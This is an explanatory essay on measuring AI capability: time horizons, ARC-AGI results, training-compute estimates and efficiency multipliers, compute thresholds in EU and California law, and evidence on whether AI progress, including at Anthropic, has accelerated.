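Testers can measure how much a model can do in one pass by making it answer immediately. If they know how long each question takes people, they can fit the usual logistic curve to the results to get a time horizon. Comparing this with the same model's horizon when it is allowed to reason in writing shows how much the model depends on written reasoning.

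The test needs questions with short answers, because a model could do part of its reasoning in a long answer. It also needs questions whose answers the model hasn't memorised. The result isn't comparable with METR's published horizons, because METR's agents reason in writing and use tools on very different tasks.

A longer horizon on such a test doesn't have to come from a deeper network. In Greenblatt's experiment at Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, and got 45% right. When the prompt also contained irrelevant filler, such as a row of numbers, it got 51%. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Earlier experiments had found no benefit from filler in models released before 2024.

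The filler gives the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, and the newer models have evidently learned to use them. It can't add depth, because the model doesn't choose the filler and so can't use it to carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. A time horizon measured without written reasoning therefore reflects training and parallel work as well as depth.

Human time is also an imperfect guide to the number of steps a calculation needs. A person adds a long column of numbers one at a time, but a network can add many of them at once. A better test of depth would include pairs of tasks that take people equally long, with only one task in each pair that can be split into parts done at the same time. To find what the architecture itself contributes, researchers would have to train networks that differ only in the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues recommend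 tracking both depth and what models can do without written reasoning, which makes sense because depth is a limit, while performance without written reasoning is a measured ability.

### Learning efficiency

Loss, density and depth don't show how quickly a system can learn something new. In 2019 François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were from that experience. By this definition, a system that masters a game after ten rounds is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if both end up playing equally well.

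Chollet's ARC-AGI tests try to measure this with tasks that are new to the system but need little prior knowledge. In the first two, the system sees a few examples of a pattern and has to apply it to another case. People find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the third test, which uses unfamiliar games instead of puzzles.

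By November 2026 the best models had almost exhausted all three, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |

Ten entries since June have scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer separates the leading models. ARC-AGI-3 still shows large gaps between other models. Inkling 2 Small is within two points of GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but almost 100 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. A good score on ARC-AGI-1's puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

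These scores are weak evidence about architecture because the models have different training data, and on ARC-AGI-3 an agent's scaffold can change its score by dozens of points. They also don't fully measure efficiency in Chollet's sense, because the leaderboard doesn't adjust for how much experience a model gained in training. A model trained on thousands of similar games could score as well as one trained on none. To compare the learning efficiency of two designs, researchers would have to give them the same training and then count how many examples or moves each needs to master a new task.

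## Measuring a model by the compute behind it

Researchers hold training compute equal when they compare architectures, but it can also serve as a rough measure of a single model's capability. More compute usually produces a better model, and it can be estimated without testing the model. The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

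### Estimating training compute

The usual method counts the operations. For each token of training text, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, has a training compute of 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

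A second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves, often around 40%. If the developer used 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second for 65 days (5.6 million seconds) at 40% utilization, the result is again 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods need different information, so analysts can use each to check the other.

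For a mixture-of-experts model, the first formula needs the number of parameters used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, using the total would overstate the compute by a factor of 20. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries problems and learns from the results) unless its tokens are added. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes another six.

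When a developer publishes none of these figures, its spending may be the only clue to a model's compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted OpenAI's spending into FLOP by guessing which chips it used, what they cost and how well it used them. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for the chips in the example, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, 10^26 about $140 million and 10^27 about $1.4 billion. But a company doesn't spend its whole research budget on one model. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and experiments use the rest.

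### Adjusting for better methods

The same number of operations produces a better model today than it did five years ago. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency multiplier, the number of times more compute that a reference year's methods would need for the same result. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP three years after the reference year has an effective compute of 27 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2.7 × 10^27.

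In 2024 a team led by Anson Ho estimated the multiplier from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The team fitted a scaling law that allowed models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, to improve from year to year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a factor of 2.7 per year. The same paper cites a similar estimate for image recognition, a halving every nine months.

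Ho and colleagues later made a new estimate from test scores, using the capability scale behind the ECI. They assume that

capability = *k* · ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They proceed in three steps:

1. They find *k* from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. The average for three Llama families is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.
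2. They calculate *b* for the most capable models of each period, leaving out models that learned from a larger one. It rose by 0.297 a year.
3. They convert this rise into compute. The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on which family supplies *k*:

| Family used to find *k* | *k* | Yearly saving, most capable models | Yearly saving, most efficient models |
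|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 30-fold |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 9-fold |

A small *k* gives a large saving because, if extra compute helps little, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to exclude them. Their full range for the most capable models is 1-fold to 50-fold.

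The higher estimates from test scores may partly reflect a real change, since they include models trained to reason. The 2024 estimate does not, because its data end in 2023. But the higher estimates also count any gains from training models for the tests, and the ranges overlap so much that the true rates could be equal. The choice of rate still has a large effect on effective compute. Three years of progress multiply a model's compute by 20 at the 2024 rate, about 200 at the sixfold rate and about 700 at the ninefold rate. An effective-compute figure is therefore hard to interpret without its multiplier and reference year.

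Each of these rates is also an average over models of very different sizes, but efficiency gains tend to be larger at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that, for models trained with 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20. That would be less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware and about a thousandth of what the 2024 estimate implies. A multiplier measured on small models could therefore be wrong by orders of magnitude for a frontier model, and vice versa.

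### Why planners and lawmakers use it

A developer has to decide roughly how much compute to buy before training starts, so compute, unlike test scores, can be used to trigger precautions before anyone knows what the model can do. Epoch AI adds that compute can be audited afterwards and compared between companies. Training a model on old test questions raises its scores without lowering the amount of compute used.

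A developer could still misreport the compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed every training run. Companies might also stay under a limit by spreading the work over several runs or by starting from an existing model. Some companies use effective compute in their own safety policies, but it is harder to audit than raw compute because the auditor has to agree with the developer on a multiplier.

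### Where compute and capability come apart

In 2025 Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind published three objections to policies based on compute. They note that compute was a reasonable stand-in for capability when the EU drafted its AI law, because the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, then used 90–99% of the compute.

Their first objection is that some compute adds far more to capability than the rest. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's first stage of training. If a model just under the EU's line, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, received 10% more compute for such training, it would reach 9.9 × 10^24, still under the line but much better at reasoning. The gap between o1 and GPT-4o somewhat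 exaggerates the effect of the training, because o1 also uses more compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as its first stage of training.

Another objection is that the usual count omits compute that improves a model indirectly. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Policies usually count only the student's own training. The usual count also omits compute used by models that write training data or grade answers during reinforcement learning. Writing synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its first training stage. The EU counts this kind of compute, but US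 President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, since revoked, did not.

Compute can also overstate capability. Developers often overtrain small models, which means training them for much longer than would be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. The extra compute makes a model cheaper to use but no more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the cost of running a model tenfold.

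The third objection is that training compute doesn't account for what happens after training. A model's tools, scaffold and budget affect what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra's scores in two scaffolds showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds that all of them set their thresholds in training compute and none attaches a duty to test-time compute. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason at length or try many times. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative and would vary with the task. AISI found, for example, that extra test-time compute hardly helped on medical conversations.

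Epoch thinks that if better training methods were the only problem, lawmakers could handle it by updating the threshold from time to time. It considers the changing mix of methods a harder problem, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to a model's capability or how the kinds interact.

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections, because a first filter only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Epoch itself makes this argument. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute, and recommends combining compute with tests, or regulating companies and uses of AI as well as models. Flagging a harmless model mainly leads to some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, nobody may look at it, so regulators also need a way to examine models below the threshold.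 The objections are a good reason not to rank two models by compute, but a weaker reason to stop using compute as a filter.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) both use compute as a filter. The example model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be above the EU's threshold but below California's.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
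| Effect of crossing it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The developer becomes a "frontier developer", with more duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Models below it | The Commission can designate them individually | Not covered |
| Who can change it | The European Commission | The legislature |

In the EU, the developer of a model above the compute threshold has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). These duties have applied since August 2025, and companies had until August 2026 to comply.

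The Commission's power to designate smaller models addresses part of Epoch's criticism. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Specialised biological models are a good test of the threshold because they may be dangerous in one field despite being trained with far less compute than a leading chatbot.

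SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Each violation can cost them up to $1 million.

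California has less flexibility than the EU. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators excluded all models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the rules by regulation, according to a California Assembly analysis. Models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation, according to the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Among similar laws elsewhere, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and one in Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

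France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to spare local companies, while experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision that would let developers contest the classification, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. *Beyond Training*, from September, still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force.

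A similar dispute has begun in the United States. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would burden small developers, because leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP. At the chip price assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which many start-ups could afford.

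But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Cheaper chips let more ordinary companies cross it, which is an argument for raising it, while better methods make the models below it more capable, which is an argument for lowering it. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, it takes about four and a half years until 10^25 FLOP can train a model as capable as 10^27 FLOP can today. At sixfold a year, it takes about two and a half. Sacks's hundredfold gap therefore supports keeping the duties light for small developers, but it is weak evidence that their models will stay harmless.

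California may soon regulate compute in a different way. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the governor published recommendations in November 2026 that would make companies report every quarter how they divide their compute, and would let the state cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The recommendations are not yet law. The cap would limit one use of compute rather than treat compute as a stand-in for capability, and it would cover test-time compute, which AI agents use when they do research. It would need a definition of "AI research" that companies can't avoid by relabelling the work.

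### From compute growth to longer time horizons

Compute is also useful for forecasting, because companies plan their spending years ahead. Whitfill and colleagues built a model that turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of time horizons. They assume that the 50% time horizon *H* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* times the efficiency multiplier *A*. They also assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which themselves need compute, and that new ideas may get harder to find. After a while, efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple *r* of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total,

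growth rate of *H* = *γ* · (1 + *r*) · growth rate of total research compute,

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if *γ* was constant, so that *H* is proportional to (*A* · *C*)^*γ*. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

Whitfill and colleagues put *γ* at about 0.454. At that value, doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. For the horizon to double every seven months, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year. After accounting for the growth in training compute, they attribute a factor of 3.5 per year to better methods, with an interval from about 2 to 37. The 3.5 figure is between the 2024 estimate and the one from test scores.

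As an illustration, Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections, which imply that the company's compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In their model, this slowdown delays the first one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and the first at 80% success by seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

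The historical trends only weakly support the model. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. A better test is to vary compute while holding the methods fixed, which Whitfill and colleagues did with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated most of the horizons from other tests. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models that had too little training data for their size. But larger models in a family nearly always do better, so a good fit was likely anyway. The curve also flattened slightly at the top. If this continues, compute has diminishing returns and the delays grow, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

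The most doubtful assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their calculation, using OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI agents can also do research, and their numbers can grow much faster than a company's staff. If total research labour grew fivefold a year and compute fourfold, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a third under the same formula.

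METR's November 2026 results are harder to fit into the model. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, and if *γ* is still 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year to produce that. If training compute grows fivefold a year, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 32, near the top of the paper's interval. Alternatively, *γ* may have risen to about 0.8, perhaps because reasoning training adds more capability per operation than the training of the Llama and Qwen models did. METR's new tasks could also explain some of the discrepancy. If *γ* can change this much within two years, the model's dates for long horizons are unreliable, though a slowdown in compute would probably still delay those horizons.

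## Converting between units and judging whether progress has sped up

METR needs at least a week to measure a time horizon, but anyone can look up a new model's score on a capability index. Forecasters therefore often convert index scores into hours, using a line fitted to models that have a value in both units. The line can give accurate time horizons for models like those used to fit it but be badly wrong for stronger ones.

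### From an index score to hours

Ho and colleagues related each model's capability *C* on their index to the logarithm of its 50% horizon in METR's original data. Their line is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 · *C* − 4.58)

GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so the exponent is 5.904 − 4.58 = 1.324, and the predicted horizon is e^1.324, or 3.8 minutes. For GPT-5, at 2.65, the exponent is 5.199 and the horizon is 181 minutes. The same calculation for other models gives:

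| Model | *C* | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes (3.5 on version 1.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes (214 on version 1.1) |

The predictions are within a factor of 1.6 of the measured values. For GPT-5, the prediction lies between METR's results on its two task suites, so the choice of suite matters as much as the error in the formula. The formula ranks o1 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reverse of their order in METR's measurements. METR's tasks mostly involve software, which Claude models tend to be better at than their overall scores suggest.

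The line has an *R*² of 0.85, so it leaves 15% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon unexplained. The typical error is therefore about 0.39 (√0.15) times the spread of the logarithms. If the horizons in a sample typically differ from the middle one by a factor of four, the predictions are typically off by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7.

The formula also converts growth rates. The horizon doubles with every 0.188 units of capability (ln 2 / 3.69). Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, which is 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. (Their main text gives about five months, but the calculation in a footnote gives about four.) The 95% interval for the yearly improvement, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months. METR's figure for models since 2023 is 4.3 months on version 1.1 of its task suite and 5.4 months on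 the original, so the two methods agree fairly well.

A regression line gives the best predictions in only one direction, so it is better to fit a new line for converting hours back into index scores than to solve this one for *C*. With an *R*² of 0.85, the best line for predicting capability from the horizon is about 15% flatter than the inverted formula.

Combining conversions adds more uncertainty. Ho and colleagues' average estimate is that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, which under the formula corresponds to a horizon 4.2 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues convert compute into hours directly, and their exponent of 0.454 gives a factor of 2.8. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of models. With only Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Llama 3.1 family, which Whitfill and colleagues also studied, the two-step conversion gives 2.8 as well.

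### Five points per doubling

A common rule of thumb is that five points on the public ECI correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues' formula implies about 4.5 points per doubling, since one unit of their capability scale equals about 24 ECI points.

In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2 and GPT-5 has 150. If the time horizon doubles every five points, the 23.8-point gap equals 4.8 doublings, a factor of 27. Multiplying GPT-4's original horizon of 5.4 minutes by 27 gives 146 minutes for GPT-5, close to the measured 138. On version 1.1, GPT-4's horizon is 3.5 minutes, so the same calculation gives 95 minutes for GPT-5, less than half of the measured 214. Four points per doubling would fit version 1.1 almost exactly.

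An improvement of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. That gives a doubling time of 4.6 months if each doubling takes five points, and 3.7 months if it takes four.

Models with equal scores can have different horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both have an ECI of 150, but Opus 4.5's horizon on version 1.1 is 320 minutes, one and a half times GPT-5's.

### Beyond the range of the data

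The difference between four and five points per doubling hardly matters for small gains in ECI, but it compounds over larger ones. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the five-point rule predicts a horizon of 20 hours for Fable 5, and the four-point rule predicts 31 hours. For a model 30 points above GPT-5, the two predictions would differ by a factor of almost three.

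Predictions from Anthropic's index, the AECI, show how a very good fit can fail. In spring 2026 a statistical consultant read the scores off Anthropic's published plot and related them to METR's horizons in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The *R*² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99. The resulting predictions were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
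| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

METR could not check the figure of 40.3 hours, which is longer than any task in version 1.1. The consultant expected this and said the 80% predictions should still be testable. According to Naam, METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, which suggests that the prediction of 5.5 hours was too high by a factor of about 1.4.

The near-perfect fit was weaker evidence than it looked, because it came from one company's models and the newer ones tended to be better on both measures, which makes a good fit likely. Epoch's index also gives a different estimate from Anthropic's. It puts Opus 4.7 only one point above Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon, so the five-point rule predicts a little under 14 hours for Opus 4.7, not 18.8.

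Long forecasts also risk confusing working hours with calendar hours. Ho and colleagues extrapolate their trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and convert this into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,920 hours at 4.4, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours. The published figure is closer to 11 weeks, so it probably uses calendar time.

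In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same kind of extrapolation to estimate the horizons he compares with real work, so the conversion may explain part of the gap he finds.

### The break in 2024

Before asking why progress has sped up, one has to check whether it has, or whether the curve only looks steeper at the end. Epoch AI tested this in April 2026 on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine learning problems.

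Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It first fitted them to only the early data and checked how well each predicted the following months, then added one more observation and repeated this. A curve with more adjustable numbers can always follow past data more closely, but it does well on this test only if it also predicts the results of later models. In its main comparison, Epoch tested predictions six months ahead, and it repeated the analysis with four ways of choosing which models to include.

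The ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

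On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best, so the test found no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. But the data included only about a year of models from before the change, so the test might have missed a real acceleration.

According to Epoch's September update, the best models have improved by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year before. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time would have fallen from ten months to about four. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

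The update shows no second acceleration among released models. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5 in June 2026. No model released in the next two months beat Fable 5.

### Anthropic's models since October 2025

Released models can be a poor guide to what is happening inside a company. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff members from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

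METR found that Anthropic's scores on the AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these include three whose training ended between July and October 2026. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and Mowshowitz explains that adding the recent internal models raised this to 1.9.

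Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best model gained 12.9 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and 22.4 points a year from then to Fable 5. The rate therefore rose by a factor of 1.7, though the error bar on Fable 5's score alone makes anything from 1.4 to 2.1 plausible. The record across all developers rose steadily during this time, so some of Anthropic's acceleration must have been catching up. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and held the record by June 2026.

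The cause is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump to Mythos Preview, suggested that the jump might be due to the model being larger than its predecessors, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. It also suggested that Anthropic might optimise more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate the AECI relative to Epoch's index. METR later said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

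In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if a project's time is split equally between coding and waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster.

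METR also says 1.9 could be misleading because the earlier period may have been unusually slow and the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't weigh the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers speed up too.

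The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed that threshold.

### One picture on two axes

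The ECI rises linearly while time horizons rise exponentially, so progress looks steady on a chart of the ECI but looks like it is speeding up dramatically on a chart of time horizons. The researcher Gregory Lewis argues that both charts show the same trend on different vertical axes, and that equal steps on either axis don't represent equal gains in capability.

The conversion formulas support the first part of Lewis's argument. If the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, a straight line in ECI must be an exponential in the horizon. Lewis finds the same relationship within METR's data. When he plots the share of tasks each model solved, the exponential becomes a fairly straight line that steepens around 2024. Each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

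Lewis thinks the exponential growth in time horizons may come from how long tasks take people, rather than from how AI improves. Studies of human test-takers suggest that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, and that a more able person is faster by a constant factor. A hard problem in advanced mathematics might take a doctoral student an hour and a layperson months of study, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If measuring ability in hours exaggerates differences between people, it may also exaggerate differences between models.

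Treating every minute of time horizon as an equal amount of capability has odd consequences. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 720 minutes. If minutes were counted this way, this one upgrade would have added more capability (400 minutes) than all previous AI progress (320 minutes).

The ECI has the same problem, because its intervals depend on assuming that scores on every test follow a logistic curve. The agreement between the two measures may not be independent confirmation either. Lewis suspects that both trends became steeper in 2024 partly because of how people had built the tests.

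METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and the longer tasks show larger differences between models. Suppose an agent's success rate on a single step rises from 98% to 99%. Its success rate on a 50-step task then rises from 36% to 61%. Progress can therefore appear to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis finds that the bend in METR's trend is close to the boundary between the two.

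Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers began training models to reason. Lewis calculates that these tests' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. The ECI's formula allows for different slopes, but it can separate the effect of better models from that of steeper slopes only if its assumed curve is right. The steady progress on WeirdML V2, a single test with a flatter slope, fits both Lewis's explanation and Epoch's.

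### What survives a change of axis

Some claims do not depend on the choice of axis at all. As an invented example, suppose a company releases three models a year apart:

| | First model | Second model | Third model | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 130 | 140 | 150 | Steady |
| Time horizon | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | Speeding up |
| Share of a test solved | 88% | 95% | 98% | Slowing down |

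All three rows put the models in the same order, and any of them could be an accurate measurement. They disagree only about the size of the steps. A claim is safe if it would remain true after any relabelling that keeps the order:

| Claim | Survives? |
|---|---|
| The new model is better than the old one | Yes |
| Company A is eight months behind company B | Yes |
| Company A got from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 faster than company B | Yes |
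| This year's improvement was twice as large as last year's | No |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress is gradually speeding up | No |

The claims about months survive because they only require knowing when each company reached a given level, not how far apart the levels are.

A sudden break is a special case because the slopes just before and just after it refer to the same place on the scale. Stretching the scale smoothly multiplies both slopes by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. If progress really became two to three times as fast within a few months of 2024, the change would also appear on a different smooth scale. Lewis's objection about test design is therefore the more serious one, because a change in the tests at that point could make the scale itself change abruptly. To check for this, researchers could recalculate METR's trend without the short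 tasks, refit the ECI without the tests published since 2024, and see whether the breaks remain.

There was a real change in AI capability in 2024. A shift in the mixture of tests can't explain o1's large gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, because that is a single fixed test. It is still uncertain how large the change was compared with earlier progress.

The finding that Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9-fold is more sensitive to the choice of axis, because it compares a rise in the lower part of the AECI with a later rise in the upper part. In the earlier example with three models and two tests, assuming a different curve raised or lowered the ratio of two improvements by a factor of about 1.5. A change of that size would turn 1.9 into about 1.3 or 2.9.

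METR's question about the cause can be answered without choosing a measure of capability if it compares how long the same progress takes with and without AI. If Anthropic would have needed two years without AI to make the progress it made in one, the ratio is two on any measure. But nobody can observe how long that progress would have taken without AI, and most of the evidence about it is in the redacted part of METR's report.

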